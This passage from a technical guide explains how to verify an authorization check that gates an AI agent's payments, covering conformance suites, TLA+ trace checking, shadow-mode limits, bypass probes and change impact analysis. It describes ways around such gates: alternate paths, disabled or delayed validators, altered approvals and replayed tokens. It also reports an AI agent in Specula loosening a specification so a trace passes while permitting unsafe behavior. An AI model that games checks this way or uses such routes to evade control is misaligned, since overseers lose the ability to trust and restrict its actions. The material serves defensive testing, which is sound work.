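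One fault made the library reject valid signatures. To check a signature with a 192-bit key, a program must shorten the message's 256-bit hash by 64 bits. The library first converted the hash to a number, which removed any zeros at the front, and then calculated how much to cut from the remaining length. If the hash began with 32 zero bits, the library cut $224 - 192 = 32$ bits instead of $256 - 192 = 64$, and the check failed. Only one hash in $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, begins this way. A program that tested 1,000 random signatures a second would need about 50 days on average to find one. Wycheproof includes a message chosen to produce such a hash. The fault was still unfixed when Trail of Bits published its account in November 2025.

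The other serious fault let an attacker turn one valid signature into a second valid signature on the same message, because the library didn't check that a number in the signature was below a required limit. If a payment tool used this library and recognised used tokens by their signatures, an agent could redeem a token once with the original signature and again with the altered one. A tool that recorded the approval's identifier instead would refuse the second payment, because the identifier would be the same.

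Passing a conformance suite shows that an implementation handles the listed cases correctly. Trail of Bits recommends rerunning the suite after every code change.

### Checking recorded traces

The payment rule covers the order of events as well as the answers, so engineers also need to check what a running system does. They can record its events and have a program search for a run of the specification that matches the recording.

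Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, did this for a Microsoft platform in which several servers keep copies of one log. Once the servers have committed an entry, none of them may replace it. The researchers wrote a specification in Lamport's language TLA+ and compared it with traces from the platform's tests. They also used a computer to explore possible runs of the specification. Together, these methods found six bugs before any affected users.

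One bug allowed a server to discard committed entries after a delayed message arrived. The platform's existing tests had triggered this bug but still passed, because they checked only certain conditions at certain points. When the researchers compared every step with the specification, the same test run failed. A payment test that checks only whether the supplier received 500 euros has the same weakness, because it passes even if the money left before the approval.

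Matching the main specification to the code took about two engineer-months, and a second, simpler specification took about a week. MongoDB (2025), a database company, describes a 2020 attempt that failed completely, with no recorded trace matching the specification. When leadership changed, the old leader stepped down before the new one stepped up, but the specification treated this as a single step. Lamport's clock has the same problem, since its two displays change at different moments. The engineers knew about the mismatch but couldn't correct for it in their scripts, and they gave up after ten weeks.

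Another MongoDB project worked in the opposite direction, from a specification to tests. Part of a product had moved from C++ to Go, and the engineers needed to know that both versions resolved conflicting edits the same way. They generated all 4,913 runs of a small specification and turned each into a test. These tests covered every branch of the code, compared with 21% for the handwritten tests and 92% for millions of random ones.

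Again, let $I$ be the set of the implementation's traces and $S$ the set of the specification's. Trace checking looks for violations of $I \subseteq S$, and generated tests look for violations of $S \subseteq I$. The payment rule requires only $I \subseteq S$, but generated tests would also catch a payment tool that refuses everything.

When two payment servers act at the same time, their logs may not show which acted first. *OmniLink* (2026) therefore searches for an order of the overlapping operations that the specification allows. It found previously unknown bugs in WiredTiger, the storage software in MongoDB's database.

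If a trace doesn't match the specification, an engineer may loosen the specification until it does, but this can also make it allow unsafe behavior. In *Specula* (2026), a system in which an AI agent writes specifications for existing code, the agent changed a specification so that a server always overwrote the end of its log. The recorded trace then matched, but the new specification also allowed a delayed message to erase a committed entry. *Specula* catches such mistakes by checking that each repaired specification still obeys basic rules.

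### What agreement leaves open

Suppose the company's new payment service has matched every decision of the old one for three months in shadow mode. If the old service approves invoices for goods that never arrived, so does the new one, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. AWS wanted to keep existing decisions because its customers relied on them. A company that replaces a safety check may want to correct the old decisions, so it also needs tests whose expected results come from the specification.

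Proofs don't remove this problem, because the specification can be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) reported two errors in the mathematical specification used by libcrux, a verified cryptographic library, and one in a correctness proof. These claims are one side of a public dispute with libcrux's developer, CE Labs, which had said that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

A shadow service also can't show that its refusals work, because they don't block anything. *ZeroGate* (2026) notes that shadow running can uncover missing connections and mapping errors but cannot demonstrate that the system prevents any action. Shadow running doesn't show that every payment requires a decision either. The nightly job that resends failed transfers may never call either service, in which case none of its payments appear in the comparison.

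### Trying to get past the check

To test complete mediation, the company has to try to make payments that the system should refuse. The following tests suit the 500-euro payment:

- **Search for another path.** List every program, credential and recovery job that can reach the bank, then try to pay through each without an approval. *ZeroGate* recommends calling the destination directly with the agent's actual credentials. An administrator's test account may have different rights, so a refusal there proves little.
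- **Disable the validator.** Stop it and request a payment. Then wait for the retries and the nightly job, since the first refusal may come from the payment tool and the later payment from somewhere else.
- **Delay the validator.** If the time limit is 5 seconds, make the verdict take 6. This exposes a check that runs alongside the payment and usually happens to finish first.
- **Alter the action after approval.** Change the amount in the request, and separately change the supplier's account number in the address book. The second change tests whether the payment tool looks anything up after the approval.
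- **Redeem the token twice.** Send it to two servers at the same moment. Then repeat the test with a single server, stopping it after the money leaves but before it records the payment.

Each test also needs a control. The company should confirm that an ordinary approved payment succeeds under the same conditions, because the bank might be refusing every payment from an empty test account. It can also remove the check on a test system and confirm that the forbidden payment then goes through. If the payment still fails, something other than the check is stopping it.

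*KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for company agents, reports several tests of this kind. When 32 identical calls arrived at once, only one claimed the approval and led to an authorized action. The system refused altered approvals and approvals meant for another recipient, and three direct attempts to reach the protected service had no effect. These probes covered only selected routes, so they do not show that other routes are blocked.

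Finding the routes is the hardest part. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) describes mapping the tools, subprocesses and data stores available to an agent, then looking for any path that produces a protected effect without authorization. The researchers found 11 bypasses and excluded the affected paths from their guarantee. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists separate bypass checks for files, shell commands, network calls and other side effects, and withdraws its guarantee for any route that avoids the gate.

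Such a map can be wrong. In an experiment in *Matoi* (2026), an inventory of paths that was falsely marked as complete led to an incorrect claim of full coverage in all 45 cases. The bank statement can reveal a path missing from the map, but only after somebody has used that path.

### Deciding what to recheck

Repeating every test after every change would be slow, and some tests interrupt payments. The table gives a starting point for each kind of change.

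| Change | Assumptions to recheck | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Placement of a validator | Every path to the bank passes the check. The bank receives the record that the validators examined. An outage stops payments. | Call the bank with the agent's credentials. Disable and delay the validator. Alter the payment after approval. |
| Token format | Only the approval service can create valid tokens. Binding, recipient, expiry and revocation still work. Old and new tokens for one approval count as one. | Run a conformance suite. Present forged, altered, expired and revoked tokens. Redeem one approval in both formats. |
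| Decision software | Decisions stay the same, including for errors and missing data. The enforcement point interprets each answer correctly. | Compare old and new software on generated inputs, then on live traffic. Include malformed requests. |
| Language model | Differences in verdicts stay within the agreed limits. The validators don't acquire more shared blind spots. Unreadable answers lead to refusal. | Compare verdicts on ordinary payments and known frauds. Test all validators together. Feed invalid answers to the program that reads the verdict. |
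| Storage | Checking and claiming a token remain one indivisible step. Used tokens and revocations survive a crash, a move or a restored backup. | Redeem a token simultaneously at several servers. Stop the system during a payment. Restore an old backup and try a used token. |

An engineer should choose the rows by what actually changes. If a new language model runs on an outside vendor's servers, the company has also changed the validator's placement.

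IEC 61508, the safety standard for industrial systems, makes this choice a formal step before the modification. Somebody submits a request describing the proposed change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. Engineers then carry out an impact analysis of how the change could affect safety, examining hazards and risks in enough detail to determine which earlier stages of work they must repeat, and how thoroughly. The organisation may authorise the change only on the basis of the results, which it must document.

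The analysis must also cover safety during the change itself and the effect of any other changes under way. For the payment system, this includes the 15 minutes in which the tools accept both old and new tokens. If another team is moving the table of used tokens to a new database that day, the company must analyse the two changes together, because an agent might present an old token to a server whose new table doesn't yet list it as used.
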